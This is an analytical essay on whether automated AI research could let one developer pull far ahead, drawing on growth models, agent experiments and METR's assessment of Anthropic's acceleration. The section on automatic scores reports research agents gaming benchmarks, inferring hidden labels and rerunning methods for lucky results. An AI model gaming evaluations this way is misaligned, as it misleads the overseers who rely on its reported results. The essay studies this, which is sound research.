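These equations assume that every gain feeds back at once. In Forethought's 2026 paper on the dynamics of intelligence explosions, a gain feeds back only after a developer has designed a change, trained a system with it and put that system to work on the next change. The paper calls the length of this loop the generation time. It proves that, however large the gain per loop, growth can reach infinity in finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. Training a leading model can take three months, and some steps in the loop will always take a while, so the author expects the generation time to have a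 minimum.

A floor on the length of each round limits how far the ratio between leader and follower can widen. Suppose each round doubles the software. With three-month rounds, a three-month lead is worth a factor of two. If both developers shorten their rounds to one month, the same lead is worth a factor of eight, and it stays at eight if the rounds can get no shorter. The gap widens while the loop is speeding up and then levels off, as in the r = 1 row of the table. Davidson and Houlden tested whether the need to retrain models would slow the explosion and found that it hardly changed their results. However, they assumed that training runs could get shorter without limit, which the 2026 paper disputes.

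The paper also shows that measuring r over a short period can't establish whether an explosion is under way, because the explosion's course depends on what happens much later. The author still thinks that faster feedback would widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind, making a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

### Unequal hardware

Real developers differ, most importantly in hardware. In Davidson and Houlden's formula, with their median allowance for duplicated work, a developer with twice the chips progresses about 1.5 times as fast from any given level of software. If the leader has twice the chips, a follower needs eighteen months to make the progress the leader made in twelve. The calendar lead, which would stay fixed between identical developers, grows from three months to about nine in the leader's first year. If the follower has twice the chips instead, it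 overtakes the leader after about nine months.

Hardware can slow concentration when it belongs to someone other than the software leader. It may also matter less as budgets grow. Hans Gundlach, Jayson Lynch and Neil Thompson model shrinking returns to computing power and conclude that even the companies that scale up fastest may gain little or no advantage on prominent measures of capability, according to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *AI* (2026). But that conclusion depends heavily on the choice of measure. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* shows that followers always catch up on measures with a maximum score, while the leader's advantage grows forever on some measures without one. Many measures with a maximum score are closely related to measures that have none.

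*Capital and industry*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the opposite case. It argues that if a small company finds a better design, companies with large data centres will scale it up before the small company can build comparable hardware. Davidson and Houlden hold hardware constant, so their headline results don't account for this.

### Experiments that wait for chips

Agents can propose changes faster than a company can test them. If every test needs a large training run, extra agents mostly wait in a queue, and the feedback loop weakens. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of another. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates it from data on AI companies and gets opposite results from two reasonable models. In the baseline model, research labour substitutes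 well for computing power. In a version that allows for the rising cost of experiments at the scale of the largest models, the elasticity is about zero, so adding research labour without adding computing power achieves almost nothing. Davidson and Houlden assume a value of 1, which lies between the two estimates.

There are good reasons to doubt the more pessimistic version. Eth and Davidson note that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. More efficient software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs, and changes to prompts and tools need little. But Chan and colleagues warn that small experiments may reveal little about what works at ever larger scales, and say that only more data can settle the question.

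If chips are the bottleneck, software progress is less likely to accelerate explosively, and a short lead is less likely to become a large one. One developer could still dominate, because the advantage moves from the developer with the best agents to the one that can run the most experiments. A developer with enough chips can keep that advantage long after its rivals have equally good agents.

### Duplicated work

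Many copies of one model may have the same idea. Growth models account for this with a "stepping on toes" term, which means each extra researcher working in parallel adds less than the last. Davidson and Houlden also account for the fact that only part of progress comes from thinking, while the rest comes from experiments. At their median, doubling the number of agents raises the pace of progress by about 23 per cent.

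Duplicated work greatly reduces the leader's advantage in the two-developer calculation. With r = 2 and their median value for the duplication term, the leader is 1.33 times ahead after one year and 1.40 times ahead after 1.8 years, compared with 1.6 and 5.1 times without duplication. The steep widening at r = 2 therefore depends on assuming that thousands of agents divide up their work almost perfectly. Duplication also makes a hardware advantage less valuable, since the extra chips mostly run extra copies of the agents.

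A developer can limit duplication by running its agents faster instead of running more of them, because a faster researcher doesn't repeat its own work. In the same formula, thirty times as many researchers speed up software progress 2.8-fold, while researchers who think thirty times as fast speed it up 5.5-fold. A company can also assign its agents different ideas and have them share results, which human labs in different companies cannot do. Davidson and Houlden say they know of no good evidence on how severe the duplication would be. Duplication also slows both developers equally, so it leaves the three-month calendar lead unchanged.

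### A ceiling on software

If software has an upper limit for a given amount of hardware, the leader's progress slows and then stops at that limit, and the follower reaches it three months later. Eventually, such a limit erases any software lead between developers with equal chips. This is the strongest reason in these models to expect several comparable developers in the end.

It is less reassuring about the time before that, because in the median run described above the gap is widest early on, when most of the possible improvement is still to come. The estimate of the ceiling is the least certain number in the model. Davidson and Houlden reach it by comparing the efficiency of AI training with that of human learning over a lifetime, then guessing how far software could go beyond the brain. They call it a massive remaining uncertainty.

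Two developers might not face the same ceiling either. Forethought notes that an explosion could stall because of limits in the system it started from, and that explosions need not all end at the same level. A leader could also use its months ahead to gain an advantage that a software ceiling does not limit. Sytsma argues that even if the capabilities of the best AI systems converge, the economic feedback from deploying them and building infrastructure may not. A company that used a three-month software lead to secure most of the next generation of chips would still be ahead after its rivals' software caught up.

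### Who gains power in each type of explosion

Software is the quickest of several feedback loops that could drive AI progress. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) add a loop in which AI designs better chips and one in which AI and robots build more of them. They expect AI to automate software research first, then chip technology, then chip production. They estimate the probability that progress would accelerate by itself once AI has automated the work, setting aside regulation and other human obstacles.

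| Type of explosion | What drives it | Chance that it accelerates | Room to grow in effective computing power | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Better AI software | About 50% | About 12 factors of ten | Owners of existing chips and the best algorithms |
| AI-technology | Software and better chip technology | About 75% | About 18 | The same, with indirect influence for the chip supply chain |
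| Full-stack | Software, chip technology and chip production | About 90% | About 23, using energy captured on Earth | All of these, plus owners of mines, energy and other industry |

A software explosion would concentrate power the most. It would most likely happen first in the United States, which has most of the computing power and leading developers. If it were large enough for the front-runner to pull far ahead, power could end up with one country or even one company. Davidson and colleagues add that the heads of such a company might use its AI to stage a coup. An AI-technology explosion would also need Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, since each controls part of the chip supply chain. A full-stack explosion would spread power the most widely and give more weight to countries that can build industry quickly, such as China and Saudi Arabia.

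Explosions in software, chip technology and chip production can follow one another, which affects how long a software lead lasts. In one scenario, a software explosion runs for about three orders of magnitude and then slows, and the other two come later and start gradually. A developer that wins the first phase would have to keep its lead through a second, when factories matter more than algorithms. Training a new model takes about three months, replacing the stock of chips takes many months, and building a chip factory takes years, so a follower with a strong industrial base would have time to respond.

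Among these categories, small software improvements can most easily break Hanson's argument in the one that Davidson and colleagues consider about as likely as not to accelerate. The explosions they consider more likely involve more countries and companies.

### Where forecasters disagree

AI 2027 is near the fast end of these models. In its median forecast, AI goes from a superhuman coder to a superintelligent AI researcher in eight months. Davidson and Houlden estimate that this equals about six years of progress at recent rates, and they give a faster explosion roughly a 20 per cent chance.

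Both groups expect AI to automate AI research and speed up progress considerably. AI 2027 relies less on r than Davidson and Houlden do, and more on estimates of how long people would need to reach superhuman AI without help from AI. They also treat the quality of researchers differently. AI 2027 estimates a fivefold speed-up from a superhuman coder and a 417-fold speed-up from a superhuman researcher, which also surpasses people at choosing what to try. Davidson and Houlden imagine a company with many fast researchers of average ability.

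If research judgement is worth that much, a developer with a few months' lead speeds up 417-fold while its follower speeds up only fivefold. This relative speed-up can open a very wide gap, but it ends when the follower builds an equally good automated researcher. If the two developers are otherwise equal, that happens after the same few months.

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, brought together people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society to discuss automated AI research. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that the participants often talked past each other because they had different pictures of how automation would go. In one picture, AI takes over a growing share of the work, and the boost to productivity grows from 20 per cent to tenfold, then a hundredfold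 and a thousandfold. In another, AI takes over the work, but improvements become too hard to find and capabilities level off early.

In the remaining pictures, research still depends on people. One relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that says the parts of a process that aren't sped up limit how much faster the whole process can get. If AI writes all the code but people still have to choose the research programme, progress is limited by how fast they can choose it. In the "expanding pie" picture, AI automates one task after another, but researchers keep discovering that further progress needs some new contribution that AI cannot yet make.

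In the first picture, a short lead can turn into a very large gap in capability, while in the second, followers catch up. Where people remain the bottleneck, a developer with ten times as many agents gains little from them, and its advantage depends on a small number of researchers whom rivals can hire. For that case, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes between a better system getting more research out of each chip and shrinking the share of tasks that only people can do. Its model assumes the tasks are hard to substitute for one another, so the tasks that only people can do eventually limit what efficiency gains alone can achieve. Many small efficiency improvements would then be worth much less to a leader than a smaller number of improvements that let its agents do new kinds of tasks.

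Data may not settle the dispute in time, because each side can explain away evidence against it. Toner and colleagues imagine someone who expects slow progress pointing to AI systems' trouble with using a mouse and keyboard, and someone who expects fast progress replying that better tools will soon fix it. In another exchange, the person who expects fast progress points to the rising share of tasks that AI can automate, and the sceptic answers that these are the easy, well-defined tasks and that progress will soon stall. Toner and colleagues conclude that it may be hard to detect or rule out an intelligence explosion in advance.

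The workshop's participants also disagreed about whether AI that is excellent at AI research would be good at much else. Some thought it obviously would be. Others expected that such systems would need a lot of new data and slow trial and error before they could run factories, develop materials or win political arguments. If they are right, a developer could lead by a factor of 500 in software and still have to wait before it could use that lead in the outside world. If the wait were longer than three months, a follower three months behind would have time to bring its own systems to the same level before the leader's had much effect.

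## Experiments in which AI agents search for small improvements

The growth models assume that research agents can find improvements, that these add up, and that rivals need time to copy them. Since 2025, several groups have run experiments relevant to all three assumptions, mostly with small AI models.

### What the agents find

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced a system of the same name that improves computer programs by trial and error. Google's Gemini models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each new version, and a database keeps good and varied versions as starting points for later rounds. Many proposals and tests run at the same time, so AlphaEvolve has no fixed number of agents.

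AlphaEvolve's clearest gain for AI research came from speeding up a kernel, a small program that does one heavy calculation on an AI chip. Google's engineers had written a rule for splitting a large matrix multiplication into pieces. AlphaEvolve searched for a better rule on half of the input sizes that Google's teams use, and Google checked the result on the other half. The new rule made the kernel 23 per cent faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent. According to the *AlphaEvolve* white paper, the search took days, while engineers had needed several months. The two percentages imply that the kernel accounted for only about 5 per cent of training time, so a developer that wants to train much faster needs gains in many other places.

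AlphaEvolve also found a new rule for assigning jobs to machines that recovers about 0.7 per cent of the computing capacity in Google's data centres. The system sped up one version of FlashAttention, the standard kernel for the transformer's main calculation, by 32 per cent. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that by May 2026 the system was a regular tool for designing the company's next AI chips. In two days it had also found better rules for managing a cache, the fast memory that holds recently used data. The same work had previously taken people months.

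In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees, gave a single agent a 630-line program that trains a small language model and let it run experiments for two days. Kahn (2026), in *'The Karpathy Loop'*, reports that the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that helped. Karpathy then applied all 20 to a larger but still small model. The time needed to train it to the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80 on eight Nvidia H100 chips, according to the newsletter writer adlrocha in *Auto-research*. Each change therefore cut training time by a little over half a per cent on average, and the agent ran 35 experiments for every change it kept. Some gains from one session did not reappear in the next, and Karpathy called them "fragile".

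Critics told Karpathy that he had rediscovered AutoML, older methods that tune AI models automatically. He replied that those methods were far weaker, because his agent could write any code, learn from earlier experiments and use the internet.

The company Prime Intellect ran a much larger search on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as efficiently as possible. In one track, contestants may change only the optimizer (the rule that adjusts the network during training) and a few related settings, and whoever needs the fewest training steps wins. In the company's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code made about 10,000 training runs in two weeks, using about 14,000 Nvidia H200 hours. Claude Code reached 2,930 steps and Codex 2,950, against a human record of 2,990.

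Prime Intellect's two agents used a great deal of computing to gain 2 per cent, and they did so by combining published methods. When Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, neither agent improved on the baseline. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) reports that agents' gains on three other small training tasks also came from combining and transferring known techniques.

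### How far the gains add up

Developers can make large gains with known techniques. METR (2026), a group that measures what AI agents can do, classified all 77 records set in another track of the speedrun between May 2024 and March 2026. Together the records cut training time from 45 minutes to 1.43, a 31-fold speed-up, or an average of about 4.6 per cent per record. Changes that METR rated shallow or moderate account for a factor of about 21, and deep ideas and breakthroughs account for the remaining factor of about 1.5.

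This is good evidence for granular innovation, although a shallow change to the speedrun could import a deep idea from elsewhere. One record gained 30 per cent mainly by switching to a newly released software library. Ideas that contestants took directly from papers and libraries account for 6.7-fold of the total, more than any other source. A contestant who could not read other people's work would have gained much less from small changes.

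Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent alongside a person. METR rated none of the four as deep, but noted that recent human records were similar. One agent discovered that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting for months, which no human contestant had noticed.

The combined value of many small gains depends on how much they overlap. Suppose agents find ten changes that would each make training 1 per cent faster on their own. If the changes are fully independent, their effects multiply, for a total gain of 10.5 per cent (1.01^10 ≈ 1.105). If each change after the first overlaps by half with those already in place, it adds only 0.5 per cent, and the total gain is 5.6 per cent (1.01 × 1.005^9 ≈ 1.056). A leading developer that shares the first five changes and withholds the other five is 5.1 per cent ahead if the changes are independent, but only 2.5 per cent ahead if they overlap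 by half.

Google's gains probably overlap little, since a rule for scheduling jobs and a faster kernel act on different parts of the system. Gains within one training recipe overlap more and can conflict. Prime Intellect's agents kept adding components and rarely tried removing any. After a thorough round of removals, Claude Code's best recipe needed about 20 fewer steps, a third of its final margin over the human record, because some of the components had been making it worse.

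### Larger models and automatic scores

A gain on a small model helps a leading developer only if it carries over to a large one. The best example from the speedrun is Muon, an optimizer that a contestant invented there and that Chinese developers later used to train the large models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. METR warns that other tricks may work only at small scale. In *AutoData* (2026), an agent used a small model to test a few hundred recipes for choosing training data. The recipes it found beat human-designed ones and also worked on models of several other sizes.

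In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic gave nine parallel copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the open AI safety problem of training a strong model when its only teacher is a weaker one. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000.

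The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems, while another worked on mathematics but failed on coding. Wen and colleagues then tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system. The gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect they failed to get a strong enough signal from the larger model, and they think the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular data and models the agents started with.

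In a follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) reported improvements that carried over better to larger models. They ran teams of five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8, and each team tried to reduce one kind of bad behaviour, such as deception or flattery, in a small model. Each attempt used about 30 minutes of training on one H200 chip, and a run lasted up to 48 hours. Across 1,601 attempted methods, the agents found an improvement for each of the ten behaviours, and the gains held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The models' scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, though within the margin of error.

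Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours the agent raised the early version's safety score to 65 per cent. The released model scores 72 per cent after Anthropic's full safety training. So agents can do useful work on a model close to the frontier, although here the agent was approaching a level Anthropic had already reached by other means.

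All these tasks can be scored automatically. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) distinguishes the speedrun and the work of Wen and colleagues from open-ended research for this reason. AlphaEvolve also needs a test that a computer can run. Many of a developer's most valuable decisions, such as which research programme to fund, have no such test.

Agents can also cheat on an automatic score. Wen and colleagues' agents worked out some of the hidden answers by submitting both possible labels for an example and seeing which one raised the score. Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 2.4 per cent of attempts, and in most of those cases the agent reran the same method in the hope of a lucky result. A lucky run can easily look like a half-per-cent gain, so a developer that does not retest its finds could accumulate hundreds of changes that do nothing.

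Google and Anthropic sell the agents they tested and choose which results to publish. METR notes a similar problem with the speedrun, whose public records include what worked but omit the failed attempts. METR also knows of no public case of anyone running agents on such a task with a very large computing budget. The largest developers can afford such runs, and their results would be the best evidence of whether one company can accumulate improvements faster than the improvements spread to others.

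### Why extra agents add less and less

Additional agents often repeat one another's work. In one test in *AutoScientists* (2026), six agents worked on the same small training program without communicating. Five of them found the same first improvement, halving the batch size (the amount of data the model sees at each step), within their first two experiments. Duplicate experiments used about a third of the budget. The agents that got further made different changes and ended with programs that could not be merged.

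If five out of six agents find an improvement almost at once, a rival's agents will probably find it too, so the leading developer gains little by hiding it. Improvements found later are more valuable to withhold because rivals are less likely to repeat them, but the leader's own agents may struggle to combine them.

Sharing notes reduces duplicated work between agents but does not eliminate it. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes two agents that shared their notes and results but still built the same two features twice within 13 minutes. The second versions did not improve the best score. Each agent could learn from the notes what the other had finished, but not reliably what it was about to try.

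Sharing can also draw every agent towards the same idea too early. *AReaL-RSI* (2026) compared three ways of organising agents that write fast kernels. Kernels from agents that shared results and had specialised roles ran in 1.9 to 27.5 per cent less time than those from agents working independently, and in 1.3 to 33.9 per cent less time than those from agents that only shared results. These ranges imply that sharing alone did worse than working independently in at least one of the seven comparisons.

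Copies of one model also tend to have the same blind spots. When Wen and colleagues let their agents choose their own directions, most settled on a few approaches. Giving each agent a different direction led to faster progress and a higher final score. In the follow-up, 98 per cent of the methods for reducing flattery used the same basic technique, but giving the five agents different human ideas to start from did not help, so it is unclear how much variety a developer can add through instructions alone. The survey *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites work in which agents explored a narrower range of questions than people do, and other work in which teams of agents did worse than their best member.

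The number of available chips limits how many ideas agents can test, even when the ideas are varied. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) reports that training one model with 486 million parameters, tiny by current standards, takes about 45 hours on a single Nvidia B200 chip. If each of Karpathy's 700 experiments took that long, together they would occupy eight chips for more than five months. Adding agents would not shorten this time, although better agents could choose fewer and more promising experiments.

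*Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) measured the combined effect by giving four tasks to one agent and then to four agents in parallel. The four agents did better on three tasks, including by 21 per cent on a programming-contest problem, but no better on a version of Karpathy's task. In the second half of the budget, their average best score on the contest problem rose by only 1.2 per cent. Letting the agents communicate did not prevent this levelling-off, but having them discard their working history and start afresh helped. On one task, a team that did so finished 15 per cent ahead of the parallel agents. These results fit Davidson and Houlden's allowance for duplicated work, although they are final scores and not rates of progress.

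A leading developer could get more out of its agents by organising them better, but methods for doing this are appearing in public papers, and elaborate ones may not be necessary. *FML-bench* (2026) compared six research agents on 18 machine-learning tasks. A simple agent that always built on its best result so far did about as well as one that searched a tree of alternatives.

### What it costs to copy

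A developer searching for improvements also runs experiments that fail, which a rival copying the improvements can skip. Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments to find its 20 changes. A rival with the list could test each change once, using about a thirty-fifth of the computing. If it trusted the list, it could test them all in a single run. Wen and colleagues published their code and outlines of the agents' methods, so a rival could skip nearly all of the 800 hours of search.

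How easily an agent can copy a method depends on what its discoverer has released. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) asked four agents to reproduce the main results of 100 recent machine-learning papers, with a limited computing budget for each.

| What the paper's authors had released | Papers the best agent reproduced |
|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | 41% |
| Code and data, but no trained model | 27% |
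| No code | 15% |

These success rates are low, which weakens the idea that any published method spreads at once. But a determined follower could try again, since each agent tried each paper only once and failed attempts used an average of 29 per cent of the budget. Many small improvements are also much simpler than a research paper, and some change only one number in a training program. Agents have done well on particular papers too. In *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (2026), they worked through four papers in twelve separate runs. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) attributes part of the difficulty to details that papers leave out, and trains an agent to work them out.

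A better way to measure how much a leak helps would be to have agents reproduce the same improvement with different amounts of information. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) is suited to this. In each of its 19 tasks, an agent receives the program behind one speedrun record and must reproduce the next improvement, either without help or with one of three kinds of hint, which range from pseudocode to a description like one in a paper. Running the benchmark with current agents would show how much searching a rumour saves compared with a full explanation.

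A follower can also search for its own improvements instead of copying the leader's. In *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026), an agent started from slow but correct code and wrote a FlashAttention kernel for one generation of Nvidia chips. The kernel beat Nvidia's own cuDNN library in 111 of 145 settings, and the open-source library FlashInfer in all 32 settings that FlashInfer supports. Google now also sells its search tool, AlphaEvolve, which was first announced as a limited release to Google Cloud customers (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025) and became generally available in July 2026. A follower that uses AlphaEvolve still has to pay for its own search, and may find different gains.

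Followers can't copy an improvement until something about it gets out. Google had been using its rule for assigning jobs to machines for more than a year when the AlphaEvolve white paper printed it in full in 2025. The rule is a formula that fits in a few lines of code, so anyone could have copied it the same day, although it suits Google's workloads and might help another company less.

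## How much faster AI companies' own research has become

A company with thousands of research agents could have many improvements like Google's scheduling rule, and outsiders could hardly count them. It is easier to estimate how fast the whole company is improving. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each published figures on how AI had changed their research, and Anthropic also let METR examine its internal records.

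A speed-up concentrates progress in one developer only if its rivals speed up less, so the relative speed-up matters most. This is the factor by which AI speeds up one developer's research, divided by the factor for its rival. If the factors are 2 and 1.6, the relative speed-up is 1.25. A follower that speeds up more than the leader will close the gap. No company has published such a ratio, since each compares itself only with its own past.

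### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. They also saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but did not try out the models.

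Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and gradable results. METR said it would not be surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The evidence that METR could publish comes mainly from a benchmark index. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many tests into one score. It estimates each model's ability and each test's difficulty together, so a model can get a score without taking every test. Anthropic keeps its own version, AECI, with about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, according to the explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. To look for an acceleration, an analyst fits one straight line to the scores before a chosen date and another to those after it, then divides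 the second slope by the first.

With the break placed in October 2025, METR got a ratio of 1.9, which would mean Anthropic made roughly two years of its former progress in one year. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and that METR found most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

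This range is probably wide partly because Anthropic's models now solve most of the questions in its benchmarks. Once a model gets nearly everything right, its score depends heavily on how hard the analyst assumes the last few questions to be. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also find that public models' research abilities are getting harder to measure as the models improve.

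*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that adding the newest unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. With public models alone, one could argue that Anthropic made a single jump when it introduced Mythos, its largest family of models, and otherwise kept its old pace. METR's analysis is evidence against a jump alone. But dprkay (2026) replotted METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, and found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits quite well.

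A one-time gain gives a developer a fixed lead that a rival can close by making the same change, while a faster rate of progress widens the lead every month for as long as rivals don't match it.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, and one Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest cause. METR guesses that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up by October 2026. With the ratio of 1.9, that would mean AI alone has made Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72). Anthropic's speed-up relative to a rival would be 1.7 if the rival gained nothing from AI and 1 if it gained equally.

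At the time of METR's assessment, the speedup came mostly from AI helping people. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers described "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from increasing further over the next year.

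Readers cannot check much of this, because Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR says Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The removed material includes details of bottlenecks and forecasts, and estimates of algorithmic progress, which would have been the closest thing to a measure of Anthropic's withheld improvements.

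Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could speed up other developers. If so, the company knows things about doing AI research that it believes its rivals do not. This is some evidence that it has improvements it hasn't shared, but not strong evidence, because companies also guard details their competitors already have.

### Why the figure falls to 1.4 with everyone included

When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell from 1.9 to 1.4. The 1.4 includes Anthropic's own models, so dividing 1.9 by 1.4 does not show how much more Anthropic has sped up than its rivals.

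Both ratios also depend on how fast progress was before the break. Suppose Anthropic's scores used to rise by 15 points a year and the industry's best scores by 20, because other companies led for part of that time. If both now rise at the same rate of 28 points a year, the ratio is 1.9 for Anthropic and 1.4 for the industry.

METR offers two possible explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, so that the other companies' scores overstate what their models can do. METR does not list Anthropic pulling ahead as an explanation. If the earlier scores were too low, 1.4 is the better guide to Anthropic's own acceleration. If the other companies' scores are inflated, 1.9 is better.

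The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offered a third reading in response to METR's assessment, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024. The frontier on Epoch AI's public index began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Developers train these models, largely by reinforcement learning, to work through a problem before answering. Nearly all of the acceleration came from OpenAI, which overtook the others and led for a while. Anthropic's progress didn't speed up until late 2025, when its rate also roughly doubled. Anthropic's rate was slightly higher than OpenAI's both before and after their respective speedups, so it caught up and took the lead.

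Each company sped up once, so the two accelerations did not combine to make the frontier move four times as fast as it did originally. nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's change should not be the same reasoning speed-up, arriving about a year later, and points out that nobody attributed the 2024 change to coding agents because agents were not yet good enough.

If this is right, Anthropic's trend changed largely because techniques spread from other developers. It would also mean that OpenAI improved much faster than before for about a year while Anthropic did not, and Anthropic still caught up. That precedent suggests a twofold speed-up at one company need not settle the race, though OpenAI's speed-up came from a new training method that others could adopt, not from many small improvements.

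Other evidence supports part of nostalgebraist's account. Epoch AI compared straight and curved trends on four measures of AI capability and found strong evidence of acceleration on three, apparently driven by reasoning models. METR also thinks that causes other than AI assistance mattered a good deal in late 2025, when Anthropic's trend changed. METR and nostalgebraist disagree about what has kept the trend steep in 2026. METR's case for AI assistance rests partly on evidence Anthropic removed from the published report, so readers cannot resolve the disagreement from public data.

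### Just under two, or about two

Three months earlier, Anthropic had given a lower figure. In its August 2026 Risk Report, the company said that AI assistance had made its internal research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR also read a private version of the report. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was a speedup of just below 2 times. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the overall speedup might plausibly exceed 2.

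Brinsa adds that METR used figures in the private version to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 for one of the company's leading indicators, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of 15 July was low. It also thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

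The difference between a speedup of just under 2 and one of about 2 may matter for company policy, but it has little bearing on concentration. An estimate with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 also cannot distinguish the two. An outsider would learn more about concentration from a comparable figure for one rival developer.

### From lines of code to better models

Some published figures are much larger than 2. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that its engineers contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before AI agents. Anthropic said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026), citing a company securities filing, put the third-quarter figure at more than 45 times the 2024 level.

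Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR whose conclusions some colleagues dispute, tried to work out what eight times as much code means for research. In the simplest version of the model, a researcher's output is

output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

where β is the share of time the researcher spent coding before AI. If researchers spent half their time coding and AI speeds up nothing else, eight times as much code gives 8^0.5, or about 2.8 times as much research. Kwa then let code and other work be better or worse substitutes for each other, and the answer barely changed. If code is a poor substitute, AI must have made coding enormously faster to produce eight times as much, and that frees up time for other work. If it is a good substitute, the same increase requires a smaller gain in speed, because people spend more of their time coding.

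A faster researcher still has to wait for experiments. Kwa cites an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, that overall research speed grows with labour to the power 0.55 and computing power to the power 0.45. With computing power unchanged, 2.8 times as much output per researcher makes the company's research about 1.8 times as fast. Doubling its research speed would take about 3.5 times as much output.

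The table extends this calculation to 45 times as much code. The elasticity of substitution is between code and the other work.

| Elasticity of substitution | Research per person, 8 times the code | Overall research speed | Research per person, 45 times the code | Overall research speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 1.7 | 3.7 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 6.7 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 1.8 | 12.2 | 4.0 |

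Kwa's estimate is stable because 8 happens to be close to the value at which substitution hardly matters. At 45, the same reasoning allows anything from a doubling to a quadrupling. The lowest result also requires AI to have made people about 550 times as fast at coding, which is hard to believe. More likely, an average line of code is now worth much less than it used to be. METR's 1.9 is below every figure in the last column, though new code may also take some months to lead to better models.

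Kwa gives reasons why eight times as much code would not mean eight times as much research. In a METR trial in early 2025, open-source developers wrote more lines for comparable tasks when they could use AI, and Kwa's rough central estimate is 1.83 times as many. After adjusting for this and for AI helping less with important code, Kwa estimates that each person does between 1.84 and 2.08 times as much research. Agents also write code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand, such as a tool that draws a diagram of a project's dependencies. Kwa's overall estimate of the increase from coding agents alone is about 2.5 times.

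Two rivals could produce the same volume of code and progress at very different rates, so that volume is weak evidence of their relative speed-up even when they count it in the same way.

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from below 1 per cent in February. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings by its own models.

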